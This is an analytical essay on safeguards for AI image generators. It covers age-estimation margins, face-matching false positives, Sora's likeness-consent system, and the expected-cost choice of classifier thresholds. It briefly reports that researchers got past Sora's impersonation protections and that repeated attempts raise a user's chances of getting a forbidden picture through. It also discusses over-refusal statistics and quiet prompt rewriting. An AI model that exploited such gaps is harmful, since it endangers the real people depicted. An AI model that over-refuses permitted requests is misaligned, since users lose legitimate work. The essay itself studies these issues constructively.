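| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 2.1% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
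| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |

The error rates here come from the counts because OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracy percentages for the two adult rows.

These results look far better than NIST's, but the tests weren't equally hard. OpenAI doesn't report the ages of the people in its images. Telling a six-year-old from a 40-year-old is easy, so software that can barely separate 17-year-olds from 20-year-olds could still have an error rate of 2% on a test with many such easy cases. The software will probably have to make the harder distinction when it screens sexual requests, since many will be for pictures of young adults.

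The drawings are harder to interpret. Flagging a cartoon child was a mistake under Sora's rule because the cartoon wasn't sexual. A company that refuses sexual drawings of children needs its classifier to recognise cartoon children, so it couldn't use one that had learned to ignore every cartoon. It would do better to estimate age and realism separately, then combine the estimates according to its written rule.

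### Choosing a safety margin

Because age estimates are uncertain, a company that wants to exclude figures who look under 18 has to set its cut-off above 18. Suppose a program's estimates are normally distributed around a figure's apparent age, with a standard deviation of 4 years. A cut-off of 21 is one standard deviation above 17, so about 16% of figures who look 17 would get through. Raising the cut-off to 25, two standard deviations above 17, would reduce that to about 2%.

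| How old the figure looks | Cut-off of 18 | Cut-off of 21 | Cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% get through | 4% get through | 0.3% get through |
| 17 | 40% get through | 16% get through | 2% get through |
| 22 | 16% blocked | 40% blocked | 77% blocked |
| 28 | 0.6% blocked | 4% blocked | 23% blocked |
| 40 | Almost none blocked | Almost none blocked | Almost none blocked |

An age cut-off of 18 is too low because it lets through two in five figures who look 17. Raising the cut-off from 21 to 25 blocks about another 14 in every hundred figures who look 17, but also another 19 in every hundred who look 28.

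This scatter gives an average error of 3.2 years, the same as the median in NIST's test, but the median algorithm in that test let through 7.8% of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 25, not the 2% calculated from a normal curve. Some of those teenagers may have looked 25, and it wouldn't be a mistake to let through an imagined figure who looks 25. But real errors may not follow a normal curve, and an algorithm may consistently overestimate the ages of some groups. A company should therefore measure its own error rates instead of calculating them from an average error.

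Erotic pictures often show more than one person, and the host has to refuse if any of them looks like a child. If two people both look 28 and the errors in their estimated ages are independent, a cut-off of 25 blocks their picture 40% of the time.

A wide margin may still be acceptable for sexual requests. A user whose harmless request is refused loses one erotic image of an imagined person, and can ask instead for people who look 40. Wrongly allowing a request gives a user virtual CSAM, which is far more serious. The cut-off depends on how much worse the company considers that mistake, and on how many requests of each kind it receives.

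The same margin would make no sense for ordinary portraits. It would block nearly a quarter of pictures of nurses, brides and office workers who look 28, with no benefit, because non-sexual pictures of imaginary children are also allowed.

The age estimate should therefore affect the decision only when there is some sign of sexual content. OpenAI did something similar with Sora. If a text prompt appeared to involve someone under 18, the company applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content rather than refusing the prompt outright. A mildly suggestive pose might then be allowed for a figure who looks 40 but be refused for one who looks 17. A company might choose a narrower margin above 18 for non-sexual nudity than for erotica, because a life-drawing student has a stronger case for requesting a figure who looks 23.

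Uploaded photographs of real people complicate this, because a harmful edit could hurt a real child. In March 2025, OpenAI blocked all edits to photorealistic pictures of children at launch, and said it would consider whether it could safely allow them later. Given how its classifier treated borderline cases, some adults must have been unable to change the background of their own graduation photographs. That is a severe restriction on a picture with nothing sexual in it, although it was easier to defend as a temporary measure.

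False refusals of sexual pictures mostly affect users who want to depict adults in their early twenties. In the example, a cut-off of 25 blocks 77% of figures who look 22, so a 22-year-old user can rarely make an erotic picture of people his age, while the rule hardly affects a 50-year-old who wants to do the same. OpenAI also acknowledges research suggesting that age-estimation software may systematically underestimate the ages of some racial groups. If so, users would have more trouble depicting adults from those groups, and they couldn't appeal with proof of age because the person depicted doesn't exist.

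A host can soften the effect by offering to redraw the figures as older instead of refusing. Most users would lose little by this, but a novelist illustrating an affair between two university students would lose more, because a couple who look 35 would not fit the story.

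## Deciding whether a picture shows a real person who has agreed

A host can judge from a picture alone how old a woman looks, but it needs other evidence to tell whether she exists. If she does, it also needs to know whether she agreed.

### Evidence that the user means someone real

The simplest evidence that a picture shows a real person is a name in the prompt. Names work well for famous people, whose faces the generator has learned from captioned photographs and can draw from the name alone, but badly for everyone else. Thousands of women are called Sarah Jones, and a novelist may give the name to an invented character. The generator hasn't learned what most of these women look like, so the name alone will usually produce a stranger's face. A user could still caption that picture with one woman's name and send it to her colleagues.

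A user who wants a likeness of a private person normally has to supply one, so an uploaded photograph is the most useful evidence. If the photograph shows a realistic person and the instruction is sexual, the host has enough reason to refuse without finding out who the person is. This will sometimes block a user who uploaded their own imaginary character. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark to its pictures, which could show that the upload came from a generator. But generators can draw real people too, so the watermark doesn't prove that the person is imaginary.

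Users can also tune a model by training it further on a small collection of one person's pictures until it can draw that person in new scenes. The prompt then doesn't need to include the person's name or photograph, so checks on the request may find nothing. A company that offers tuning as a service can inspect the collection and ask for the person's consent beforehand, but no company can ask when users tune a downloaded model themselves.

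Finally, the host can compare the face in the finished picture with a database of real faces. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. The best software is now very good at this. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms could find the portrait from a photograph taken in full profile ten years later.

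Face matching can find only people who are in the database, and a host is unlikely to have a photograph of somebody's colleague or classmate. It therefore protects actresses much better than private individuals. A weak match also does not show that a face is imaginary. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that a search always returns the nearest face, and that the similarity score alone does not reliably show whether the person is in the database.

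### The problem of chance likeness

A host could add more people to the database, but then more imaginary faces would match somebody by accident. Suppose that two unrelated faces match falsely once in a million comparisons. The chance that a generated face avoids a false match with one person is 0.999999. To avoid a false match with everyone, it has to do this N times, where N is the number of people in the database. If f is the false-match rate for one comparison, the chance of at least one false match is:

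1 − (1 − f)^N

| People in the database | Chance that an imaginary face matches at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% |

Even with the smallest database, a host whose users made a million pictures of imaginary people a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. To keep this error rate at 1% with a million people in the database, the host would need a threshold at which unrelated faces match only once in 100 million comparisons. The software would then miss more pictures of people who are in the database.

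The formula comes from NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which warns that it doesn't fit every algorithm. Some adjust their scores so that false matches don't increase with the size of the database.

The false-match rate also varies between groups. Grother gives figures for one algorithm comparing men aged 20 to 35 from the same region, using a single threshold looser than the one in the example. Pairs of Eastern European men matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of West African men about once in 1,550. By the formula, a picture of an imaginary Eastern European man checked against 10,000 men from his region would have a 34% chance of a false match, compared with over 99% for an imaginary West African man. A host that used one threshold for everybody would refuse far more pictures of some groups than of others.

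These rates come from photographs of real people, and generated faces can behave differently. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) tested nine collections of synthetic faces at a loose threshold, at which unrelated people match about once in 1,000 comparisons. Nearly every synthetic face matched someone in two large sets of real photographs, even when the generator had never learned from those photographs. The formula predicts this, and it predicts the same for a third set of about 10,000 people. But for one of the synthetic collections, one program matched 97.4% of the faces to that third set and another matched 0.3%. A host therefore has to measure the false-match rate on its own generator's pictures.

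Asking staff to confirm each match would help less than one might expect. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) showed people photo line-ups containing an innocent man whom software had picked as the closest match to a suspect. Viewers were more likely to choose the innocent man, and more confident about it, when the software had searched a larger collection, because a larger collection contains better look-alikes. Staff could compare the two pictures side by side instead of relying on memory, but even professional examiners doing this were right only about 70% of the time in an earlier study the paper cites.

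### Whom the user meant and whom viewers recognise

Software may match an imaginary face to a real woman's. Under a rule of reference, a picture shows her if the user meant her, so the match is an error. The match may be correct under a rule of resemblance, where a picture shows her if viewers would recognise her, because her colleagues could also mistake the face for hers.

A rule against pictures that resemble a real person would, if taken literally, forbid almost every realistic face. If a face falsely matched one person in a million, it would match about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. To be workable, the rule would have to cover only people whom the likely viewers know, and the host doesn't know who those people are.

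As Benn argued, resemblance alone doesn't make a picture a depiction of someone, so accidental look-alikes favour the rule of reference. The rule is harder to apply when a user keeps a picture of an imaginary woman because she looks like his neighbour. Nothing in his request shows that he now means his neighbour, and a face search won't help unless the neighbour is in the database. The host can realistically act only if she later reports the picture or he shares it under her name.

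Composite faces are harder to judge. Grother describes face morphs, single pictures that combine two people's photographs and resemble both of them. Both rules would forbid a sexual picture with such a face, since the user chose two real people and either person's friends might recognise them. If the user instead blended photographs of fifty women into a face that resembled none of them, he might not mean any of the fifty, and nobody would recognise them, although they might still have a complaint on Benn's account. A host can avoid this puzzle by refusing to use any real person's photograph as the starting point for a sexual picture, since someone who wants an imaginary person doesn't need one.

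That policy also covers a picture that puts an imaginary face on a real woman's body. A face search would find no match, but the woman might recognise herself by a tattoo.

The best reason not to rely on the user's intention alone is that a generator can memorise faces from its training data. A user may ask for an imaginary woman and get a close copy of a real one. He had no real person in mind, but the picture comes from her photograph and her friends can recognise her. She has a legitimate complaint against the company, though not against the user. A rule for deciding whom a picture shows should therefore cover where the face came from as well as whom the user had in mind.

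To find out how often this happens, Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared how close synthetic faces are to real people with how close different real people are to each other. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. Three of the nine collections of synthetic faces scored above 50 against photographs used to make them, and the worst, CemiFace, scored 93. Five of every 55 pictures of each CemiFace "person" were copies of real photographs, but the score was still 89 without them. In most of the collections, however, a synthetic face usually resembled several people, and its ten closest real photographs most often belonged to six to eight of them.

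*FaceKit* (2026), a study of generated faces of patients with rare diseases, made a similar comparison. It kept some real photographs out of training and found that the generated faces were no closer to the training patients than those photographs were. But a few copies may not show up in such averages. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) names IDiff-Face as one of two collections where copying seems most apparent, yet IDiff-Face scored below 50 in the later test.

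These tests are better suited to auditing a generator before release than to judging one picture. They also require access to the training data, which the makers of large generators often don't disclose, so outsiders usually can't run them.

Resemblance is still useful evidence of what the user meant. If a prompt describes an actress without naming her and the result matches her face, the match is unlikely to be an accident. The same resemblance is much weaker evidence if the prompt asked only for "a woman on a beach".

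### The privacy cost of checking every face

To protect private individuals by face matching, a host would need pictures of them, including pictures of millions of people who have never used an image generator. It could then identify strangers in any photograph users uploaded, and it would have a record of whose likeness each user had sought. Police might demand the database. Thieves might also steal it, and the people in it could not change their faces as they could a stolen password.

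A refusal could reveal who is in a picture. If the host told users whom a picture matched, a man could upload a stranger's photograph to learn her name. The host should tell users only that the picture may show a real person.

A reasonable compromise is a small database of famous people, which the host searches only when a picture is sexual or might deceive. Other people could ask to be added. Requiring them to ask puts the burden on potential victims, as OpenAI's opt-out form for public figures does, but this is less objectionable when it isn't the only protection. For people not in the database, the host should rely on the user's request and any uploaded photographs.

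### How Sora asked for consent

Some companies let people give permission in advance. The best-documented example is Sora, OpenAI's video generator and social app. When OpenAI launched the second version in September 2025, it said the app would block videos of real people unless they had enrolled their own likeness through a feature it first called a "cameo" and later a "character".

To enrol, users recorded themselves. OpenAI's *Characters* advised them to film in a well-lit room and make different facial expressions. A recording is better evidence than a ticked box, because an impostor needs convincing footage of the right person. But Common Dreams quotes the campaign group Public Citizen as saying that researchers got past the protections against impersonation within 24 hours of launch.

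The person then chose who could use their likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could add instructions, such as never to appear in violent or political videos. A strict mode limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people could revoke access to their likeness at any time, and could see and delete every video that used it, including other users' drafts. Seeing drafts is especially valuable because victims of fabricated pictures often don't know the pictures exist. Nobody could download a draft, but deleting a published video didn't remove copies that people had already saved elsewhere.

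The scope of consent proved harder to control. In OpenAI's tests, Sora's safeguards blocked 98.4% of forbidden sexual videos that used someone's likeness. But the programmer Simon Willison quotes a person who found a Sora profile full of videos of women with large, pregnant bellies and recognised it as fetish content. Such videos needn't contain nudity, and Willison doubts that a classifier could anticipate every fetish. He warns people to consider this before letting strangers use their image. Someone who agrees to appear in strangers' jokes hasn't agreed to appear in fetish videos, even if the app's settings allow it.

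Sora users couldn't make videos of living public figures, or of anyone else living, unless those people had enrolled. At the time, OpenAI's rules for still pictures allowed users to depict public figures who hadn't opted out. Hollywood was still unhappy with Sora. MPR News (2025) reports that United Talent Agency demanded consent, credit and payment for its clients. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) says that OpenAI added safeguards and promised to answer complaints "expeditiously".

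By March 2026, OpenAI also let users animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. An attestation is much weaker evidence than enrolment because it comes from the user instead of the person shown. OpenAI partly made up for this by allowing users to do less with these photographs than with enrolled likenesses. This is sensible, because a host should allow less when the evidence of consent is weaker.

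### Depictions of the dead

The dead can't enrol, and at first Sora let users depict many of them. WYSU (2025) mentions fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that after people sent Robin Williams's daughter Zelda videos of her father, she accused their makers of turning human lives into "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs". OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that the estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to stop, without saying what counted as recent.

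Within days, OpenAI went further. It paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice objected, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. King died in 1968, so the pause was not limited to people who had died recently. OpenAI now said that a public figure or their family should have the final say on depictions of that person, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025).

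Family control makes sense soon after a death, when relatives are grieving and usually know what the person wanted. It makes less sense a century later, since few people would let a dictator's great-grandchildren veto an unflattering film about him. OpenAI's approach also helped only those whose relatives found the videos and complained. A clearer policy would require the family's permission for realistic depictions for a fixed period after a death, with exceptions for documentary and satire. California's 70-year publicity right covers commercial use, and a shorter period would probably be enough for this policy. A host should refuse sexual pictures of the dead even if the family agrees to them.

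### What happened to Sora

OpenAI published its revised rules on likeness on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for developers' access. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to Sora's heavy use of computing power when OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. So the closure isn't evidence that people disliked the opt-in system, or that it failed.

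Sora's closure exposes a weakness in the right to withdraw consent, because the controls for finding and deleting videos were part of the app, while saved copies can circulate indefinitely. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) reports on the harms that continue after the closure.

Sora may return in another form. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, relays an October report that OpenAI was negotiating to transfer Sora to a start-up making tools for film studios. The start-up's founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides hadn't settled the terms. Any transfer should exclude the likenesses that users enrolled, since their consent to appear in friends' videos doesn't cover use in a studio's software.

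### Whether a remote check can establish consent to an intimate picture

Sora didn't offer intimate videos. Its permissions would have been too general for them under the EU AI Act, because *Article 5* requires explicit and specific consent to the particular video being generated.

| Consent must be | What Sora did | What a service for intimate pictures could do |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Let people choose whether to enrol | Ask the person privately, and let her refuse without telling the user |
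| Specific | Accepted one permission for many future videos | Ask again for every picture |
| Informed | Showed people the videos that others had made of them | Show her the full request beforehand, and send the result to her first |
| Unambiguous and explicit | Had people enrol themselves and choose who could use their likeness | Record her clear agreement in a live video |

Confirming her identity is the easier part. The service only has to compare a live video with one photograph, which mostly avoids the chance lookalikes that turn up in a search of a million people. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a random stranger would almost never pass, though the likely impostor isn't a random stranger. Grother warns that face recognition struggles to tell identical twins apart, who make up about 0.7% of Americans, and that attackers may present fake footage to the camera. The service would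 also need proof of her age, not just an estimate from her face.

It is much harder to establish whether she agreed freely. A violent partner could stand behind the phone and tell her what to say, and the recording would look the same. A photographer can speak to a model alone before a shoot, though that doesn't rule out pressure. No procedure gives certainty, and the law presumably doesn't demand it. But a remote service is less likely to notice that something is wrong, and its mistakes would harm the people who most need protection.

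A service could plausibly meet the European standard if it makes intimate pictures only of the user herself, checks her identity and age live, asks for her agreement to each picture and sends the result to nobody else. A service that makes such pictures for someone else should find it much harder, because the person requesting them has a reason to pressure or deceive the person pictured into agreeing.

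Even the first kind of service would be awkward for the woman who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction. To prove that the photograph shows her own chest, she would have to show the company her body on camera, and she might reasonably prefer to ask her surgeon.

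## Setting classifier thresholds

Checks on age, identity and consent usually give a score rather than a definite answer, so the host has to decide how high the score must be before it refuses. It may be right to refuse a request with only a 1% chance of being forbidden if the forbidden picture would be bad enough.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a request is forbidden, F the cost of refusing a permitted request, and M the cost of a missed violation. If the host allows the request, the expected cost is pM. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, because the refusal is a mistake only if the request was permitted. Refusing is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

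p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the host should refuse whenever p is above 1%. The ratios below are invented.

| Possible violation | M compared with F | Refuse when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic sexual picture of an apparent child | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| Fabricated nude of a real adult | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
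| Convincing false news picture of a politician | 50 times | 2% |
| Erotic picture of a plainly adult imagined person, where the host doesn't offer erotica | Equal | 50% |

Nobody can measure these ratios, but the moral arguments affect them. A fabricated nude wrongs the woman it shows, so M stays high even if the user could get a similar picture from another program. If the only objection to a picture is that it might lead to harm, M depends on how much harm a refusal prevents, which may be very little if the user can easily make the same picture at home.

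A company that is unsure about a causal claim can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that missing a certain kind of drawing does harm worth 5,000F, and a 90% chance that it does harm worth 100F. Then M is 590F, and the threshold is about 0.17%. If better evidence about the drawings changed these estimates, the company would adjust the threshold without changing the classifier.

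F varies too. Most people refused an erotic picture of an imagined couple lose little, but a woman refused a picture of how she might look after breast reconstruction loses something important to her. A host can reduce F by offering a good alternative, such as the same figures drawn older, which justifies a lower threshold.

A company might count only its own losses, using fines for M and cancelled subscriptions for F. It would then refuse too much wherever the law punishes missed violations but not false refusals, as the EU's ban does, because its accounts would hardly reflect what artists lose when it wrongly refuses them.

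### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden. It can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier. The looser one catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the permitted ones. The stricter one catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3%.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 50 | 10 |
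| Permitted requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 300,000 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Total cost if M is 1,000F | 100,000F | 310,000F |
| Total cost if M is 10,000F | 550,000F | 400,000F |

The stricter threshold catches 40 more violations but blocks about 250,000 more permitted requests, or about 6,250 false refusals for each additional violation caught. It is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than 6,250 times as bad as a false refusal. Someone could reasonably accept that ratio for virtual CSAM, but it would be hard to justify for a misleading picture of a senator.

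Only about one in 6,250 of the extra requests that the stricter threshold blocks is forbidden, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests.

Real hosts can be much larger. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, or about 570 million a day, a false-refusal rate of 0.5% would wrongly block nearly 3 million pictures a day.

### Scores and probabilities

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the requests given a 2% chance of being forbidden really are forbidden. A classifier's scores may not be calibrated. Hive's scores add up to 1 across the classes, but this doesn't show that they are calibrated, because any set of scores can be scaled to add up to 1.

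Poor calibration often arises because developers train classifiers on data with a much larger share of forbidden pictures than real requests contain. Suppose half the training examples were forbidden, and a picture scores 0.9. In the training data, that score means odds of 9 to 1 that the picture is forbidden. If only one request in 10,000 is forbidden in practice, the odds fall to about 9 to 10,000, a probability of roughly 0.09%. Under the invented ratios in the table, the host should still refuse a picture that might be virtual CSAM, but should narrowly allow one that might be a fabricated nude.

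This correction assumes that forbidden requests in practice resemble those in the training data, which may be false. The host can check by having staff label a sample of real requests, but this is hard to do for very small probabilities. If the system gives each request in a group a one-in-10,000 chance of being forbidden, staff would have to label about 100,000 of them to find ten violations. Most hosts will find it easier to compare the error rates of a few candidate thresholds, as in the example of 10 million requests.

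Repeated attempts are another complication. If each attempt at a forbidden picture has a chance m of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 5%, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 13%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is only partly true. The prompt check will usually return the same result for the same prompt, but the generator may draw a different picture each time. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore do as much good as a stricter threshold, and it burdens permitted users much less. OpenAI's 24-hour pause for people who look for abusive material works partly by limiting attempts.

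A refusal is also evidence about the next request. Under the looser threshold, a forbidden request is 190 times as likely to be refused as a permitted one. If someone repeats a refused request, the chance that it is forbidden is about 1.9%, up from 0.01% before the refusal. After a second refusal it would be 78% if the two errors were independent, but they usually aren't. For example, a painter who works on nudes may be refused ten times for the same innocent reason.

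Ordinary users also accumulate refusals. Over 100 permitted requests, a user has a 39% chance of at least one false refusal under the looser threshold and a 95% chance under the stricter one, again assuming errors are independent. A host that suspended accounts after a single refusal would soon suspend a large share of its customers.

### An absolute ban and an uncertain detector

OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors in every circumstance, but M must still be finite. If M were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and the company would have to refuse any request with the slightest chance of producing such a picture. Even a request for a portrait of a bus driver has some tiny chance of producing one, so the company would have to shut down its generator.

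Absolutist moral theories, which hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, have the same difficulty. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill him when he isn't, an absolutist has to decide how sure they must be that he is before they shoot.

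Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute rule to acts that might break it. The first treats an act as wrong if it has any chance of breaking the rule, which makes almost everything wrong. The second applies the rule only when you are certain the act would break it, which is almost never. The third sets a threshold of risk, below which good consequences can justify the act and above which nothing can.

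Jackson and Smith object that a threshold leads to paradoxes when there is more than one risky act. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and two skiers each threaten a different group and each have a 6% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but not both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be nearly 12%.

The problem is far worse for an image generator. In the example of 10 million requests, each picture that the looser threshold allows has only about a one-in-200,000 chance of being forbidden, but the host will almost certainly produce at least one forbidden picture every day.

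In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the paradox disappears if the rule is based on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk you impose on him, but neither faces the combined risk. Similarly, a woman can object if a host takes too great a risk of fabricating a nude of her, but she has no complaint of her own about small risks to millions of other people.

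Huemer thinks this reply has absurd results. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is a 10% risk per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city. A host that looked only at the risk to each woman and ignored the total would make a similar mistake. It could produce 50 fabricated nudes a day and excuse itself because nobody could have predicted whom they would show.

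Still, the reply is right that a total leaves out how the risk is distributed. If one man tries 14 times to get a nude of the same colleague, all the risk falls on her, and she has a much stronger complaint than any of 14 women who each face one attempt. This is another reason to limit repeated attempts, particularly with the same uploaded photograph.

The reply works less well for pictures of imaginary children, because an imaginary child can't object. An absolute ban on those pictures needs another justification, such as what they express or the risk to real children, and it is then unclear why the risks from separate pictures shouldn't add up.

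In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. In his example, you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would rather go to a big game. He treats keeping a promise as better than any ordinary pleasure and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so you ought to paint.

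For an image generator, this argument would require refusal only when a request has at least a 50% chance of being forbidden. That is a very weak requirement when one request in 10,000 is forbidden. But the argument doesn't imply that every risk below 50% is acceptable, and a company needs a way to weigh smaller risks.

Huemer would give the rule a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the act breaks it, as the formula does with M. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what is distinctive about such moral theories, and he also finds it strange that an act could be entirely innocent at a probability of 27% and strictly forbidden at 28%. The formula avoids the second problem because the two expected losses are equal at the threshold, so a small error near it does little damage.

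A finite threshold is also compatible with a ban that has no exceptions. If the host knows a picture would be virtual CSAM, no money, medical purpose or artistic talent the user offers can justify making it. The formula is consistent with this because F counts only what people with permitted requests lose, not the satisfaction of a man who wants a sexual picture of a child. Similarly, no benefit to society justifies a criminal court in punishing someone it knows to be innocent, but courts convict without absolute certainty because they could never convict anyone if they required it.

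An absolutist may object that the host still accepts 50 violations a day to spare its other users some inconvenience. That is true, and a good reason to ask which services the host needs to offer. Closing the whole generator would be an enormous loss, but refusing all erotica would be a much smaller one and might prevent most of the violations.

### What tests have measured

To use the formula, a company needs both of its error rates, but most published tests give only one. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the miss rate on sexual prompts was 0.52% for the main model, 1.04% for a second version and 2.07% for the earlier Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four misses in a set of 193 prompts, and OpenAI didn't find any of the differences in missed violations statistically significant. With one miss in 193, the true rate on such prompts could be anywhere from almost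 zero to about 3%.

The main model's miss rate was 1.64% for the residual category, which includes compromising pictures of real people. All the test prompts were attempts to produce forbidden pictures, so the test can't measure false refusals, and a system that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

OpenAI's figures for Sora 2 are more useful because they include both rates. In the example of 10 million requests, blocking 96% of forbidden requests and 3.8% of permitted ones would mean 40 missed violations and 380,000 false refusals. This surely overestimates false refusals for ordinary users, since most of their requests are easier to judge than those in a test of sexual content.

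Independent researchers have begun to test image generators for false refusals. *OVERT* (2025) describes a benchmark of harmless prompts in sensitive categories, along with a separate set of harmful ones. The paper reports false refusals in several leading models across many categories. Models that handled more of the harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one company changed its threshold. Models differ in quality as well as strictness, and a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. The researchers also rewrote the harmless prompts to get the models to accept them, but the new prompts often lost the original meaning. A host that quietly rewrites a request instead of refusing it can cause the same loss without the user knowing why.

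Unequal error rates also affect the choice of threshold. OpenAI's new CSAM classifier missed a much larger share of abusive images tagged as showing Black people than of other abusive images. If scores run low for one group, the same cut-off corresponds to a higher probability of abuse for that group, so the host is in effect accepting more risk to those children.

A lower threshold for pictures of Black people would catch more of the abuse, but it would also block more innocent pictures of them, and the software would have to guess everyone's race first. Better training data seems a fairer solution. Rodriguez and colleagues note that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so a test by skin tone or lighting might show more precisely where the classifier fails. They also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police database, to perform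 differently.

A nudity classifier that relies heavily on how much skin is visible will tend to give higher scores to pictures of swimmers and breastfeeding mothers. The test set for its threshold should include many such pictures, because a sample of ordinary portraits would make the false-refusal rate look much lower than it is for these pictures.

### Settings for developers and changes of policy

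Companies that build products on somebody else's classifier can often choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's general moderation model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category. A children's drawing app could refuse at a low sexual-content score, while a tool for art historians could refuse only at a much higher one.

OpenAI gives developers some help in choosing a threshold by publishing the area under its model's precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of violations caught, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The model scores 0.950 for sexual text and 0.872 for sexual text about minors, but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. These figures are for text, and the document gives none for images. Developers also can't tell from these scores how the model will perform at a particular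 threshold, and precision will be lower if violations are rarer among their users than in OpenAI's test.

Moving a threshold can't correct a classifier that learned the wrong rule. If a company decides to allow artistic nudity but not erotica, a classifier trained to find nudity will give both high scores. Newer systems take the written policy as input, so in principle the company only has to rewrite it.

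Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested how well image guardrails adapt to different policies. They used an image editor to turn harmful pictures into harmless near-copies, for example by changing a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the same 62 pairs under five policies, ranging from one that allowed everything to one that forbade even a kiss. The researchers measured most results by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

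Models did fairly well under conventional policies and badly under unusual ones. One safety model, QwenGuard-7B, scored 85 on the benchmark that came with its training data but averaged 33 across the five policies. It rejected a picture of a gun in a museum even under a policy that expressly allowed historical displays of weapons. In another trial, a model trained on examples labelled under the policy that allowed everything classified every picture as safe under all five policies.

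Under a policy that permitted sexually suggestive pictures but forbade gratuitous violence and some other things, the best model's F1 score was only 23. This may be partly because few pictures broke the policy, so a few false alarms would lower the score sharply. But the low score is a bad sign for a company that wants different rules for Germany and Japan, or that wants to allow pictures of imaginary adults after years of refusing them.

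Piao and colleagues' own method averaged 49.4, hardly better than the 48.7 of the general-purpose model they started from. The test was small, and larger reasoning models may follow an unfamiliar policy much better. Until a company has tested this with its own rule, it should treat a change in the policy text like a new classifier and measure both error rates again.

### Separate thresholds

A host can avoid most of the mistaken refusals that the stricter threshold causes by applying it only where violations are common. Suppose that 200,000 of the 10 million daily requests are for sexual pictures, and that those requests include 900 of the 1,000 violations. The host applies the stricter threshold to requests for sexual pictures and the looser one to all others.

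| | Violations missed | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold for all requests | 50 | About 50,000 |
| Stricter threshold for all requests | 10 | About 300,000 |
| Stricter for sexual requests only | 14 | About 55,000 |

The host catches 36 more violations than with the looser threshold alone but makes about 5,000 more false refusals, or roughly 140 for each extra violation caught instead of 6,250. The real reduction would be smaller, because the classifier probably makes more mistakes on sexual requests than on landscapes, but it should still be large.

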